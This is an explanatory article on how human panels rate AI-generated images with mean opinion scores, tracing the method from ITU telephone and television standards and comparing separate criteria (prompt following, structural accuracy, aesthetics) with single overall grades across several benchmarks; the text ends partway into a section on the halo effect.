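# Mean Opinion Scores for Generated Images: Rating Prompt Following, Structural Accuracy and Aesthetic Quality Separately

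## Opinion scores and how they came to be used for generated images

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of people's ratings of something on a fixed scale, usually from 1 to 5. Engineers have used these scores for decades to measure how good telephone calls sound and how good television pictures look. Companies that build text-to-image models, AI systems that generate pictures from a written description (the prompt), now use them too. They ask panels of people to rate the pictures, and use the averages to compare models and see where each is weak.

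*MEF* (Dong, Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the example prompt "three cats and two pillows on a sofa". Suppose a model responds with three cats, one pillow and a sofa in soft evening light, and one of the cats has five legs. A rater gives the image a 3 for prompt following (how fully it shows what was requested in the prompt) because a pillow is missing. The rater gives it a 2 for structural accuracy (whether the things in it are complete, well formed and physically plausible) because of the extra leg, and a 4 for aesthetic quality (how good it looks). Another rater might well give it a 4 for prompt following because they think the cats matter more than the pillows, and the prompt gives no basis for deciding which rater is right.

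Averaging over many prompts and more than one rater dampens such differences and shows a model's general strengths and weaknesses. In tests by Dong and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 4.52 for prompt following and 3.17 for aesthetic quality, while Midjourney V6.1 averaged 3.36 and 3.38. A developer at Midjourney could see from these scores that the model needed to improve much more in following prompts than in how its images looked.

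### The score and its scale

If $N$ people rate an image and person $i$ gives it the mark $u_i$, the mean opinion score of the image is

$$\mathrm{MOS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i$$

A mean opinion score is the average of the marks that observers give, so marks of 3, 4, 4 and 2 give a score of 3.25. Calculating this average is the first step of the analysis in *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), better known by its number, BT.500. It is the standard for television tests from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets standards for telecommunications and broadcasting. BT.500 indexes each mark by observer, test condition, picture and repetition. The analyst averages over the observers first, and can then average over the pictures and repetitions to get one figure for each condition.

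The scheme fits generated images without much forcing. The model takes the place of the test condition and the prompt takes the place of the picture, while each fresh image from the same prompt counts as a repetition. Dong and colleagues calculate a model's score on one criterion in two steps, averaging first over the evaluations of each prompt and then over the prompts:

$$\bar{a}_p = \frac{a_{p,1} + \dots + a_{p,k}}{k}, \qquad M = \frac{\bar{a}_1 + \dots + \bar{a}_n}{n}$$

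Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $k$ the number of evaluations of each prompt, and $a_{p,r}$ the result of evaluation $r$ on prompt $p$. The average $\bar{a}_p$ measures how the model did on prompt $p$, and $M$ gives every prompt the same weight. GPT-4o's 4.52 is a score of this kind. "Mean opinion score" can therefore mean the score of a single picture or of a whole model, so it helps to check which one a table reports.

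The scale of 1 to 5 comes with a standard set of labels:

| Mark | Label |
|---|---|
| 5 | Excellent |
| 4 | Good |
| 3 | Fair |
| 2 | Poor |
| 1 | Bad |

This is the absolute category rating scale. Each person sees or hears the items one at a time, once each and in random order, and picks one of the five words for each item. The analyst then converts the words to numbers, which is open to criticism because people may not perceive the five words as evenly spaced. Dong and colleagues keep the numbers but replace the general-purpose words with written descriptions of what an image must be like to earn each score on each criterion.

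Opinion scores were first used for telephone calls, which listeners rated while sitting in a quiet room. ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality*, or Recommendation P.800, sets out this kind of test. ITU approved it in August 1996 to replace an earlier Recommendation, P.80, and it is still in force. It requires the talker's room to have a volume between 30 and 120 cubic metres, a reverberation time under half a second, and background noise below 30 decibels. If the room is the same for everyone, differences between the scores must come from the line or the people.

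Television testing adopted the same discipline. BT.500 dates from 1974 and has had fifteen revisions, the latest in 2023. It covers room lighting, viewing distance (3.2 picture heights for ordinary high definition) and viewer screening. A session should last no more than half an hour. The analyst discards the scores from about the first five presentations, which give viewers' opinions time to settle.

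BT.500 also warns that results from most of its methods vary with the range of quality that viewers see, so ITU considers it inappropriate to interpret them in absolute terms. People tend to spread their marks over the whole scale, so a middling picture scores higher among bad pictures than among excellent ones. A 3.9 in one test may therefore represent a different quality from a 3.9 in another.

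### What changes when the picture is generated

In a test of television picture quality, an engineer takes a source recording of the best quality the format allows, sends it through the system under test, such as a compression program, and asks viewers to judge the result. The ITU calls the source the reference image and says it must be free of defects for the results to be stable. In one ITU method, viewers rate both the reference and the processed version, and the analyst uses the difference between the two ratings.

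A generated image has no undistorted original to compare it with. This also causes problems for automatic measures of quality. *AGHI-QA* (2025), a study of AI-generated pictures of people, reports that traditional measures suit natural images with distortions but fall short on generated ones. Early work on generated images relied instead on measures such as the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance. These describe how image features are distributed over a whole set of pictures, so they are of little use for scoring a single picture.

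Absolute category rating still works fairly well for generated images, which have no original to compare against, because viewers rate each item on its own anyway. Deciding what they should rate is harder. Television viewers who give a picture a low score are mostly reporting damage such as blur, noise or blocky patches, but a generated image can be perfectly sharp and still show a cat with five legs.

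Generated images also have to be judged on whether they match the prompt, a question that did not arise when listeners rated telephone calls. A picture can be attractive and free of visible flaws and still show the wrong thing. Dong and colleagues give the example of a Chinese prompt for an orca. The Chinese word for the animal consists of the characters for "tiger" and "whale", and the resulting image showed a tiger with the mouth of a whale. Researchers at the 2025 QoMEX conference, a meeting on the quality of multimedia experience, also identified this loss of the prompt's meaning as a problem distinct from those of natural content.

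The Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG), an international body of researchers from industry and universities, considers an instruction like "Rate the quality of this video" too coarse for generated content. In the description of its project *Subjective and objective assessment of GenAI content (SOGAI)*, the group calls for questions about specific aspects, including prompt consistency, adherence to a style and overall plausibility. The answers would still be subjective because users expect different things, and VQEG considers the judgment of whether an image adheres to its prompt inherently subjective.

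Scores also depend on chance, because a text-to-image model normally gives a different image each time someone runs the same prompt. Dong and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a model with itself. When they scored one image per prompt, the probability of finding a significant difference between two sets of images from the same model was as high as 30%. When they averaged the scores of four images per prompt, it fell below 5%. A small gap between two models may therefore be due to chance if a study scores only one image per prompt.

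### Marks and choices

In an absolute rating, the rater scores a single image on its own. In a pairwise comparison, the rater looks at two images and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. Both formats are also used outside AI. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), Recommendation P.910, lists absolute category rating and pair comparison among the standard test methods, and which to use is still an open question for ordinary video. Gutiérrez and Brunnström (2026), reporting on VQEG's December 2025 meeting, mention a study of live sports streaming by Jingwen Zhu in which pairwise comparison was better than absolute category rating at identifying the best encoding decisions.

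Companies that make generative models use both formats. Dong and colleagues report that the developers of DALL·E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion use pairwise comparisons and convert the results into Elo scores, which place all the models on one ranking, as in chess. The teams behind Kolors, an image model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and Wan, a family of video models, use mean opinion scores, and Wan's team rates 14 separate sub-criteria. University researchers have mostly tried to do without a human panel, at first by training models to predict human preferences and more recently by asking general-purpose AI models to judge the images.

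Dong and colleagues see problems with both formats when a company uses only one. A ranking from pairwise choices doesn't show what each model is good or bad at. Separate scores do, but to rank the models from them, someone has to decide how much each criterion counts, and a professional designer will decide differently from a casual user.

The "MEF" in the paper's title stands for Magic Evaluation Framework, which ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of the Chinese company ByteDance, published on 22 September 2025. It consists of 377 prompts, a marking procedure, a separate pairwise ranking and quality checks. The prompts cover film, art, entertainment, aesthetic design and functional design, and most of them test several abilities at once. Each model produces four images per prompt, and experts mark these from 1 to 5 for prompt following, structural accuracy and aesthetic quality. The experts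 see the images from all the models side by side, which departs from pure absolute category rating. For the ranking, experts and members of the public choose between pairs of anonymous images; the published results are based on 62,736 expert and 106,287 public comparisons. ByteDance included its own model, Seedream 3.0, which came first with the public and second with the experts, behind GPT-4o. The framework is still useful because the paper documents nearly every step from the choice of prompts to the final averages, so readers can inspect the decisions behind a score, including the questionable ones.

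### Where the standards stand in 2026

ByteDance had to make those decisions itself because no standard covered them. VQEG's project aims to standardise both the way people rate generated content and the automatic measures that could replace human raters, but this work is far from finished. Gutiérrez and Brunnström list two talks in the project's session at the December 2025 meeting, both about neural codecs, which are AI programs for compressing images and video. Unlike an image generated from a prompt, a compressed image has an original to compare it with, so most of the older rating method still applies.

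The ITU's closest work to a rating method for generated images is about video. On 4 September 2026, China submitted a *Study on Subjective Quality Assessment Methods for AI-Generated Video* (2026) to Working Party 6C, part of the ITU study group responsible for BT.500. It is an information document, well short of a standard.

ITU's finished texts on generative AI deal with subjects other than opinion scores for generated images. On 17 October 2025, ITU approved Recommendation F.748.57, *Technical requirements and assessment methods of generative artificial intelligence enabled multimedia applications* (2025), with support from Baidu, China Mobile and China Unicom among others. It assesses a whole application, including its range of tasks and how it interacts with users. ITU's contents list has clauses on result quality, testing metrics and testing methods, but its summary doesn't mention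 a rating panel or scale. A companion text from the same month, *Artificial intelligence generated content* (2025), sets requirements for AI-generated images and has an appendix on calculating metrics for them.

As far as ITU's public summaries and contents lists show, no ITU text yet prescribes how a panel should rate generated images. *Executive Summary, SG12, June 2026* (2026), from the ITU committee responsible for opinion scores, lists new projects on how people should rate cloud gaming and written text, but none on generated images. A new edition of P.910 followed on 29 July 2026. ITU's summary describes its scope as the quality of video, audio and the two together, and does not mention generated material. A separate Recommendation on requirements for AI-based image generation systems was planned for 2026, but it was not among the texts that ITU's multimedia group moved forward in July.

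Researchers take what they can from the older standards and devise the rest. *Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs* (2026), which covers pictures that an AI model has altered on instruction, is a typical case. The researchers followed BT.500 for the viewing conditions, with controlled lighting and displays, and used a five-point scale. They needed new criteria: perceptual quality, whether the edit carries out the instruction, and whether the parts of the picture that should have stayed the same did so. The original picture is again available for comparison, but only as a partial guide, since an edited image identical to it would have failed. The researchers then averaged the three scores with equal weight into one overall score, a step that the Magic Evaluation Framework leaves out.

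## Why several scores instead of one overall grade

Scoring each image on several criteria takes more work than giving it one overall grade. People who do it offer four reasons: one grade can hide opposite strengths, raters combine the criteria in different ways, developers need to know what to fix, and users need different things. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

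### Opposite strengths behind one grade

*MEF* (Dong et al., 2025) reports the following scores for six models. The paper gives no overall score; the last column is a plain average of the other three.

| Model | Prompt following | Structural accuracy | Aesthetic quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.52 | 4.23 | 3.17 | 3.97 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 4.23 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.83 |
| Imagen 3 | 3.96 | 3.79 | 3.12 | 3.62 |
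| Ideogram 3.0 | 3.91 | 3.71 | 3.07 | 3.56 |
| Flux 1.1 [pro] | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.15 | 3.35 |
| Midjourney V6.1 | 3.36 | 3.31 | 3.38 | 3.35 |

ByteDance makes Seedream and also ran the panel that scored it.

Midjourney scores 0.23 higher than Flux for aesthetic quality, and Flux scores 0.12 higher for prompt following. In Dong and colleagues' experience, a gap of more than 0.1 is usually statistically significant. The two models have the same average, so someone who saw only the averages would miss these differences.

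However, the table supports using two scores more strongly than it supports using three. The six models rank in the same order on prompt following and structural accuracy, and in a different order only on aesthetic quality. The aesthetic scores also span only 0.32 points, compared with 1.16 for prompt following.

All six models have since been overtaken. Seedream has reached version 5.5, and even that version entered Arena's image ranking in eleventh place in late November 2026, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena is a website where people vote on anonymous outputs.

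Newer human scores look quite different. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, had professional reviewers mark 18 models from 1 to 10 on five criteria. Alignment corresponds to prompt following, real-world fidelity is about getting facts and physical objects right, and creative generation covers tasks such as design and visual storytelling. Eight of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Alignment | Quality | Aesthetics | Real-world fidelity | Creative generation |
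|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 8.96 | 9.48 | 9.19 | 8.80 | 8.78 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 8.65 | 8.79 | 8.65 | 8.45 | 8.46 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 7.21 | 7.03 | 6.84 | 7.27 | 6.61 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 6.59 | 6.55 | 6.39 | 6.22 | 6.43 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 5.65 | 5.56 | 5.52 | 5.17 | 5.40 |
| GPT Image 1 | 5.48 | 5.20 | 5.32 | 4.98 | 5.10 |
| FLUX 2 Pro | 4.66 | 4.57 | 4.42 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| GLM Image | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.31 | 2.35 | 2.46 |

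The scale, prompts and reviewers differ from ByteDance's, so the numbers in the two tables aren't comparable. Alibaba produced both this benchmark and the Qwen models. GPT Image 1, which gave developers access to GPT-4o's image generation, came ninth of the 18.

One overall grade would have hidden very little here. Alignment and aesthetics rank all 18 models identically, and the other three criteria each give the same ranking except for one swapped pair of neighbouring models. The best new models may really be better at everything, but a halo effect, in which a rater who likes an image marks it up on every criterion, would produce the same pattern. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

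Li, Hu and colleagues describe one trade-off that they say a single score would obscure. Seedream 4.5 beat the newer Seedream 5.0 on quality and aesthetics but lost on creative generation, which they take as a sign that ByteDance prioritized creative ability over basic image quality. Those scores came from an AI model they trained as a judge. Their human reviewers rated Seedream 5.0 higher on all five criteria, by about a full point on quality, so the trade-off may be an artifact of the AI judge.

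In other recent comparisons, one model does score higher than another on some criteria and lower on others. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, gives human opinion scores on four criteria for 400 prompts. Meituan's model matched Alibaba's Qwen-Image on alignment and plausibility, beat it on realism and scored slightly lower on aesthetics.

The gaps are wider in some tests where AI models did the scoring. In *AIBench* (2026), a test of academic illustrations, Qwen-Image-2512 narrowly beat Nano Banana Pro on aesthetics (56.45 to 55.04) but scored far lower for showing the right components (32.27 to 87.80). In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests images generated from several reference pictures, GPT-Image-1.5 followed instructions as well as its successor, GPT-Image-2 (90.3 to 90.1), but did much worse at avoiding unrequested changes (56.8 to 84.5). In *GenOlympiad*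 (2026), GPT-Image-2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro performed about equally well overall, but Seedream did better on physical consistency.

How much information a single grade loses depends on the models and tasks. Nobody knows this before collecting the separate scores, which is a reason to collect them at least some of the time.

### Raters who combine the criteria differently

The next argument is about the raters. Suppose that two people look at the same image and agree about everything: it deserves a $p$ for prompt following and an $a$ for aesthetic quality. If rater $i$ gives prompt following the weight $w_i$ and aesthetic quality the rest, that rater's overall grade is

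$$g_i = w_i\,p + (1 - w_i)\,a$$

and the two grades differ by

$$g_1 - g_2 = (w_1 - w_2)(p - a)$$

A beautiful picture that doesn't match most of its prompt might have $p = 2$ and $a = 5$. A rater who gives prompt following a weight of 0.7 would grade the picture 2.9 overall, and one who uses a weight of 0.3 would grade it 4.1. Rounded to whole marks, these grades are fair and good. An analyst would record a disagreement about quality, although the raters agree on both scores and differ only in how they weight them.

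The weights make no difference when $p$ and $a$ are equal, so the problem is greatest for images that score high on one and low on the other. These are also the images for which a single grade loses the most information. Hiring more raters doesn't fix the problem, because the average score still depends on how that panel weights the two qualities. A panel of designers could give the same image a different score even if they agreed with the first panel on $p$ and $a$.

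Real raters don't apply a formula like this, but people who build datasets of human preferences have had to deal with the same problem. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes two solutions. Raters for ImageReward, a dataset and scoring model, first scored each image for alignment, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images overall, and the ranking had to be consistent with those scores. The makers of another dataset told raters that image quality takes precedence over alignment. That rule should make the rankings more uniform, but it also means they record the researchers' priorities instead of the raters'. Researchers still use joint judgments too. For *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026), raters gave three images a single ranking based on alignment, aesthetics and coherence together.

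With separate scores, raters don't have to weigh the criteria against each other, but they still have to weigh different things within each one, as with the cats and pillows on the sofa.

Annotators can still disagree widely when they rate a single criterion. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) asked six professional annotators to rate images from three models, made from 30 prompts, on a scale of 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from visual artefacts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.39. On 62.2% of the images, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. The study didn't collect an overall grade for comparison, so it can't show whether separating the criteria helped.

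### Finding out what to repair

The most practical argument for separate scores is that a developer who learns that a model scored 3.35 overall knows that it needs work but little else. Eldesokey and colleagues make this objection to overall preferences in general, because they show what people like without separating the reasons.

Three criteria are often too coarse for the purpose, however. Seedream 3.0's 4.23 for prompt following looks healthy, but Dong and colleagues also checked individual abilities, giving an image 1 if it met a requirement and 0 if it didn't. On negation, as in "a living room without a coffee table", Seedream averaged 0.28 and GPT-4o 0.98. Only about 2% of the 377 prompts involve negation, so such a failure barely moves the main score. (It also means that the 0.28 rests on very few prompts.)

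The same thing happens with the newest models. The AI judge in *Qwen-Image-Bench* ranked GPT Image 2 first on all five criteria, but those rankings don't show how poorly it did on anatomy. The judge also scored 56 narrower points, and the best result of any model on anatomical fidelity was an average of 20.9 out of 100. An image gets 0 on such a point for a clear defect, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellence, so at least 65% of the best model's images had a clear anatomical defect.

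In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) had three people rate each image on four five-point criteria and identify missing or distorted objects and the regions that had lowered its scores. They found that some models failed at edits by generating an entirely new picture, and others by returning the original unchanged. Either failure could score 1 for following the instruction, though a developer would presumably fix them differently. Separate scores narrow the search for a fault, but someone still has to look at the images to identify it.

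### Users who need different things

A missing pillow may matter less to an illustrator than a missing label would to someone making a diagram. Midjourney V6.1 came 16th overall in ByteDance's expert ranking but ninth on art prompts. Dong and colleagues attribute this partly to experts giving less weight to prompt following in art. Their separate scores suggest that Midjourney also ranked higher on art because it followed art prompts better than prompts in general (3.69 against 3.36).

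An artist choosing a model wouldn't have needed separate scores, because an overall grade for art prompts alone would have been enough. So the differences between users are partly a reason to report results by type of use, which a panel can do with one grade or several. Separate scores help most when a user's priorities don't match any of the reported uses.

They also leave out some of what users care about. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports that 13 production professionals found no single best model. They found that GPT Image 2 suited precise commercial work, while FLUX.2 Klein suited rapid exploration of ideas. The article is weak evidence because it appears on the blog of Everypixel, a company that offers image generation. Still, users do need speed, and image scores don't measure it.

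### What one mixed score gains and loses

Li, Kou and colleagues (2024), in *AIGIQA-20K*, instead combined perceptual quality and alignment with the prompt in one score. They generated 20,000 images with 15 models, and 21 people rated every image from 0 to 5. The raters saw each image beside its prompt and a translation into their own language. The organisers of the NTIRE 2024 challenge used the resulting 420,000 ratings for a competition in predicting image quality automatically.

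Not everyone who had to predict the score knew what it measured. In *About the MOS scores*, a post on the competition's forum, avinab19 (2024) asked whether the raters had judged alignment, image quality or both. An organiser replied that the raters had seen the image and text together, and that the score therefore covered both.

A single score per image suits a competition because programs have one number to predict, and the organisers can rank entries by how closely the predictions match it. Raters don't have to learn to keep the criteria apart. The average of 21 ratings per image is also fairly steady, whereas some larger datasets have only one person's judgment for each image or pair.

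The researchers' own analysis shows what they lost by using a mixed score. They varied classifier-free guidance, which controls how strongly a model holds to the prompt. Higher values favour alignment over the look of the picture, and lower values do the reverse. When they moved the setting away from its default, the mixed score fell slightly. They explain that the gain in one quality doesn't make up for the loss in the other, which is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it. Images with low guidance may have looked better and matched their prompts worse, or they may have been worse in both respects.

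Their finding on long prompts has the same weakness. Nearly all the models scored slightly lower on long prompts than on short ones, which Li, Kou and colleagues attribute to poorer alignment, because the part of a model that processes the prompt can only handle a limited amount of text. But long prompts might also lead to crowded, less attractive images. Finding out would require new ratings, because a middling score among the existing 420,000 could come from an attractive image that doesn't match the prompt, a poorly made image that does, or an image that is mediocre in both respects.

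### The case against separate scores

The most obvious objection to separate scores is that they take more work. ByteDance's procedure uses 377 prompts, four images per prompt, two experts and three criteria, which makes 9,048 marks for each model. One overall grade would need 3,016. The extra marks probably take less effort than the first, because the expert has already read the prompt and studied the image, but each criterion also needs its own instructions, training and checks.

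With a fixed budget, every added criterion means fewer images or fewer raters. Li, Kou and colleagues list 125,244 ratings for 2,982 images in AGIQA-3K, an earlier database in which people marked quality and alignment separately. That is 42 per image, twice as many as in AIGIQA-20K. At that rate, AIGIQA-20K's 420,000 ratings would have covered 10,000 images instead of 20,000. The larger and more varied collection may well be more useful than the second score for training a program to predict quality.

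The other objection is that a buyer who has to choose one model must combine the scores anyway. Several 2026 benchmarks do this for the buyer, in different ways. Li, Hu and colleagues weight the criteria equally in their AI judge's overall score, while *MDMR-Bench* sets the weights by hand. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives six criteria weights of 30, 20, 15, 10, 20 and 5%, with 20% for aesthetics.

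Publishing the scores separately at least lets a buyer test different weights. With the MOSS-Image weights, Ideogram 4 beats Qwen Image 2512 by 63.87 to 55.31, although Qwen leads on aesthetics by 3.46 to 2.74. If the other criteria kept their proportions, aesthetics would have to count for about half of the total for Qwen to draw level. On these scores, Ideogram is therefore the better choice for almost anyone who doesn't care about looks above all. For Flux 1.1 and Midjourney V6.1, by contrast, a small change in the weights is enough to change which model scores higher.

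An overall grade from a person has one advantage over any weighted average, because a rater can treat a serious failure as decisive. If someone asks for an orca and gets a superb picture of a different animal, the image might score 1 for prompt following and 5 for each of the other criteria. Its plain average would be 3.67, even though it would be useless to that person. Dong and colleagues similarly write that other strengths count for little if an image misses the core of its prompt. ByteDance's pairwise ranking allows such verdicts but requires a second round of judgments.

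## What each criterion covers and how raters keep them apart

An excellent picture of the wrong animal loses marks only for prompt following if the raters agree to count the mistake once. Many faults could lower two or three scores, so raters need a definition of each criterion and a way to handle cases the definitions don't settle.

### What counts under each criterion

In *MEF*, prompt following means how closely the image matches the prompt in meaning. Dong and colleagues count all the pass-or-fail checks on individual abilities under this criterion. These checks cover written text, the number and size of objects, textures, facial expressions, actions and the relations between things. If the prompt asks for a smiling man and the man in the image frowns, the image loses marks for prompt following, however convincing the frown is.

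Structural accuracy is about whether the things in an image are complete, and whether their structure and relations to each other fit common sense about the physical world. Errors include an extra finger, a cup with a detached handle, and a dog as tall as a house. The criterion covers only things that are in the image, so a pillow that sinks into the arm of the sofa should lower the score, but a missing pillow shouldn't.

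Aesthetic quality means visual appeal from an artistic point of view. The experts consider the image's composition, its light and shadow, how it renders its style, and whether its colours go together. The definition doesn't mention sharpness or noise, which were the main concern in television tests.

These definitions overlap most on style. About 64% of ByteDance's prompts involve a style, and "style rendering" is also part of aesthetic quality. One of the prompts asks for a mountain valley as an ink wash painting. An attractive oil painting should lose marks only for prompt following, because it uses the wrong medium, while a clumsy ink wash painting should lose them only for aesthetic quality. This works as long as the experts judge style rendering by how well the image executes the style it has, and consider whether the user wanted that style only when they rate prompt following.

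Raters need to make a similar distinction when judging how people or objects in an image relate to each other. If a prompt asks for two people shaking hands and the image shows them standing apart, the fault is in prompt following. If they are shaking hands but their fingers fuse together, the fault is structural.

### How other schemes divide the same ground

University researchers have often used fewer criteria, or different ones. In *AGIQA-3K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 21 students set two sliders for each image, one for alignment with the prompt and one for perceptual quality. The perceptual score covers technical problems such as blur, artefacts such as missing or extra limbs, unrealistic proportions or lighting, and aesthetic weaknesses. For alignment, the researchers gave the subject of the prompt more weight than details and style.

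In *AIGCIQA2023*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) had 28 students rate 2,400 images for quality, authenticity and correspondence. Quality meant clear outlines, recognisable content, rich detail, and good colour and contrast, which is close to what television engineers mean by the term. Authenticity meant whether the image looks real or the viewer can tell that an AI made it. Correspondence meant how well the image matches the prompt. *Quality Assessment for AI Generated Images with Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes an extended version of the database that keeps the three names but explains authenticity partly as naturalness and harmony, which could easily lead a rater to give a different mark.

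The RichHF-18K dataset, from *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), has criteria much closer to ByteDance's: alignment, plausibility and aesthetics, plus an overall grade. Meituan's panel uses four criteria in *LongCat-Image Technical Report*, and Alibaba's uses five in *Qwen-Image-Bench* by Li, Hu and colleagues.

| Scheme | Match with the prompt | Sound construction | Good looks | Further scores |
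|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEF | Prompt following | Structural accuracy | Aesthetic quality | None |
| AGIQA-3K | Alignment | Part of perceptual quality | Part of perceptual quality | None |
| AIGCIQA2023 | Correspondence | Mostly authenticity | Partly quality | None |
| RichHF-18K | Alignment | Plausibility | Aesthetics | Overall |
| LongCat-Image | Alignment | Plausibility | Aesthetics | Realism |
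| Qwen-Image-Bench | Alignment | Spread over several criteria | Aesthetics | Quality, real-world fidelity, creative generation |

In the last row, Li, Hu and colleagues divide structure among several criteria, which are made up of 56 narrower points. Human anatomy counts toward aesthetics, animal anatomy toward real-world fidelity, and gravity, reflections and shadows toward quality. A woman's sixth finger therefore lowers the aesthetics score and a cat's fifth leg lowers the real-world fidelity score, even though they are the same kind of mistake.

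Three of the six points under aesthetics also depend on the prompt. Raters judge whether the lighting suits the prompt's scene, whether the image conveys the mood described, and whether the style is the one requested. ByteDance would treat at least the last as prompt following, so "aesthetics" scores in two reports can measure rather different things.

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images on six attributes and overall. Ratings for having the right objects and for arranging them correctly were strongly correlated, which supports putting both under prompt following. Anatomical errors and other visual artefacts were only weakly associated, which gives less support to a single structural score. But the raters often marked artefacts as not relevant, which left fewer comparisons and made the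 results noisier.

### Why realism sometimes gets its own score

*LongCat-Image Technical Report* separates plausibility from realism. Plausibility covers distorted anatomy, unnatural proportions and violations of physics, while realism is how hard it would be to tell the image from a photograph. A face with everything in the right place can still lack realism if it looks like wax.

Meituan had a practical reason for the split. Its researchers found that even a small share of AI-generated pictures in the training data could give a model's images a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. They kept such pictures out of the earlier stages of training, and later rewarded the model for images that an AI-image detector classified as real. These changes may explain why the model beat Qwen-Image on realism but only matched it on plausibility, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison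 to prove it. A combined score would have shown a smaller lead, and readers couldn't have told which criterion it came from.

Realism doesn't apply to every image. A cat in a watercolour should have four legs, but raters shouldn't mark the painting down for not looking like a photograph. *AGHI-QA* avoided this problem by adding "a real photo of" to every prompt. A benchmark with many artistic prompts, like ByteDance's, would have to leave the realism score blank for many of its images or tell raters to judge how convincing a watercolour looks as a watercolour.

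None of ByteDance's three definitions mentions waxy skin on a well-formed face. Texture counts towards prompt following when the prompt specifies it. Otherwise, an expert would probably lower the aesthetic quality score, though another might see waxy skin as a departure from the real world and lower the structural accuracy score. Li, Hu and colleagues put the plastic look under quality.

### Hard cases

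The next table shows which score raters would lower in four awkward cases if they applied the published definitions literally. The researchers don't discuss all of these cases, so several entries are inferences from the wording.

| Image | MEF | AGIQA-3K | AIGCIQA2023 | LongCat-Image | Qwen-Image-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cup floats in the air, as requested | Structural accuracy | Perceptual quality | Authenticity | Plausibility | Quality |
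| A perfect tiger appears instead of an orca | Prompt following | Alignment | Correspondence | Alignment | Alignment |
| A beautiful portrait has a six-fingered hand | Structural accuracy | Perceptual quality | Authenticity | Plausibility | Aesthetics |
| A requested word has a spelling mistake | Prompt following | Alignment | Correspondence | Alignment | Creative generation |

The floating cup is one of ByteDance's examples of "anti-realism", which occurs in about 8% of its prompts. Under a literal reading, a model that floats the cup as asked would lose marks for breaking the laws of physics, while a model that leaves it on a table would lose marks for ignoring the prompt. It makes more sense to excuse the impossibility that the user asked for and judge everything else, so the cup may float but still needs a handle. ByteDance's pass-or-fail check for anti-realism counts only towards prompt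 following, which fits this approach. GPT-4o passed it 95% of the time and Midjourney V6.1 44%.

The guidelines in *ImageReward* (2023) similarly hold imaginary beings to their own anatomy. Spider-Man should have two legs and a unicorn one horn, so a unicorn with three horns is wrong. In *EVALALIGN* (2024), annotators instead exclude surreal and science-fiction images when they answer questions about common sense. This prevents unfair marks, but it also means that nobody checks common sense in the images that require the most invention from a model.

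A user can also ask for something ugly. *Position* (2025) describes a test of HPSv3, a program that scores images by predicted human preference, on deliberately unattractive photographs. HPSv3 scored them well below clean-looking generated images that didn't fit the prompt, even though the prompt asked for the unattractive features. Human raters could make the same mistake if they had to give one overall grade. With separate criteria, they can at least give such a photograph a 5 for prompt following. The mark it deserves for aesthetic quality depends on whether the panel values conventional beauty or success at the intended effect.

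The perfect tiger is easy to rate, but ByteDance's actual image was harder because the tiger had a whale's mouth. Judged as a tiger, it has the wrong mouth; judged as an orca, it has almost nothing right; and judged as an invented creature, it might be perfectly well formed. Dong and colleagues give it as an example of ambiguity between prompt following and structural accuracy. A panel could decide to judge structure by the real animal that the image most resembles. The hybrid would then lose marks on both criteria, and the perfect tiger only on prompt following. The ImageReward guidelines don't settle this, because they require an object to have the shape and characteristics it ought to have without specifying whether that object is the one in the prompt or the one in the picture.

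A detailed checklist doesn't necessarily help. The 16 points that Li, Hu and colleagues list under alignment cover the subject's number, colour, shape, size, material, actions and surroundings, but none is simply whether the right subject is there. Human reviewers who give alignment a single overall mark can still penalise the tiger, but someone who worked strictly through the list would have to find a less obvious reason to do so.

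For the six-fingered hand, ByteDance's experts should lower the structural accuracy score and leave the other scores unchanged. Under the ImageReward guidelines, raters instead grade errors partly by how much they spoil the picture. An image of a car whose tyres have come away from the body gets 4 out of 7 if the picture is still coherent overall, but 1 if the error seriously damages its beauty or coherence. A sixth finger would therefore lower the score of a beautiful portrait less than that of an ordinary snapshot, and a developer couldn't tell from the score whether the model had become better at hands or just better at portraits.

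In Alibaba's scheme, anatomy makes up one sixth of the AI judge's aesthetics score. A portrait that scored zero on anatomy and full marks on everything else would still get 83 out of 100 for aesthetics. *AGHI-QA* also combines structure and beauty, in a single score for perceptual quality. But three annotators separately recorded which of six body parts were visible in each image and which were distorted, so a developer can still identify a distorted hand.

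Spelling mistakes belong to prompt following when the user has asked for particular words. If the prompt asks only for a busy street and the model fills the shop signs with gibberish, there is no requested text to compare with the signs. This fault seems to fit better under structural accuracy, since people expect real signs to have real letters. A badly formed letter in a requested word that is spelt correctly also seems to belong there, provided that people can still read the word.

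### The halo effect and the rule against it

Even with good definitions, raters see the whole image at once, so their opinion of one quality can influence their scores for the others, which is called a halo effect. An expert who loves the light in a portrait may not notice a sixth finger when rating structural accuracy, or may be more generous when rating prompt following if a hat the prompt asked for is missing.

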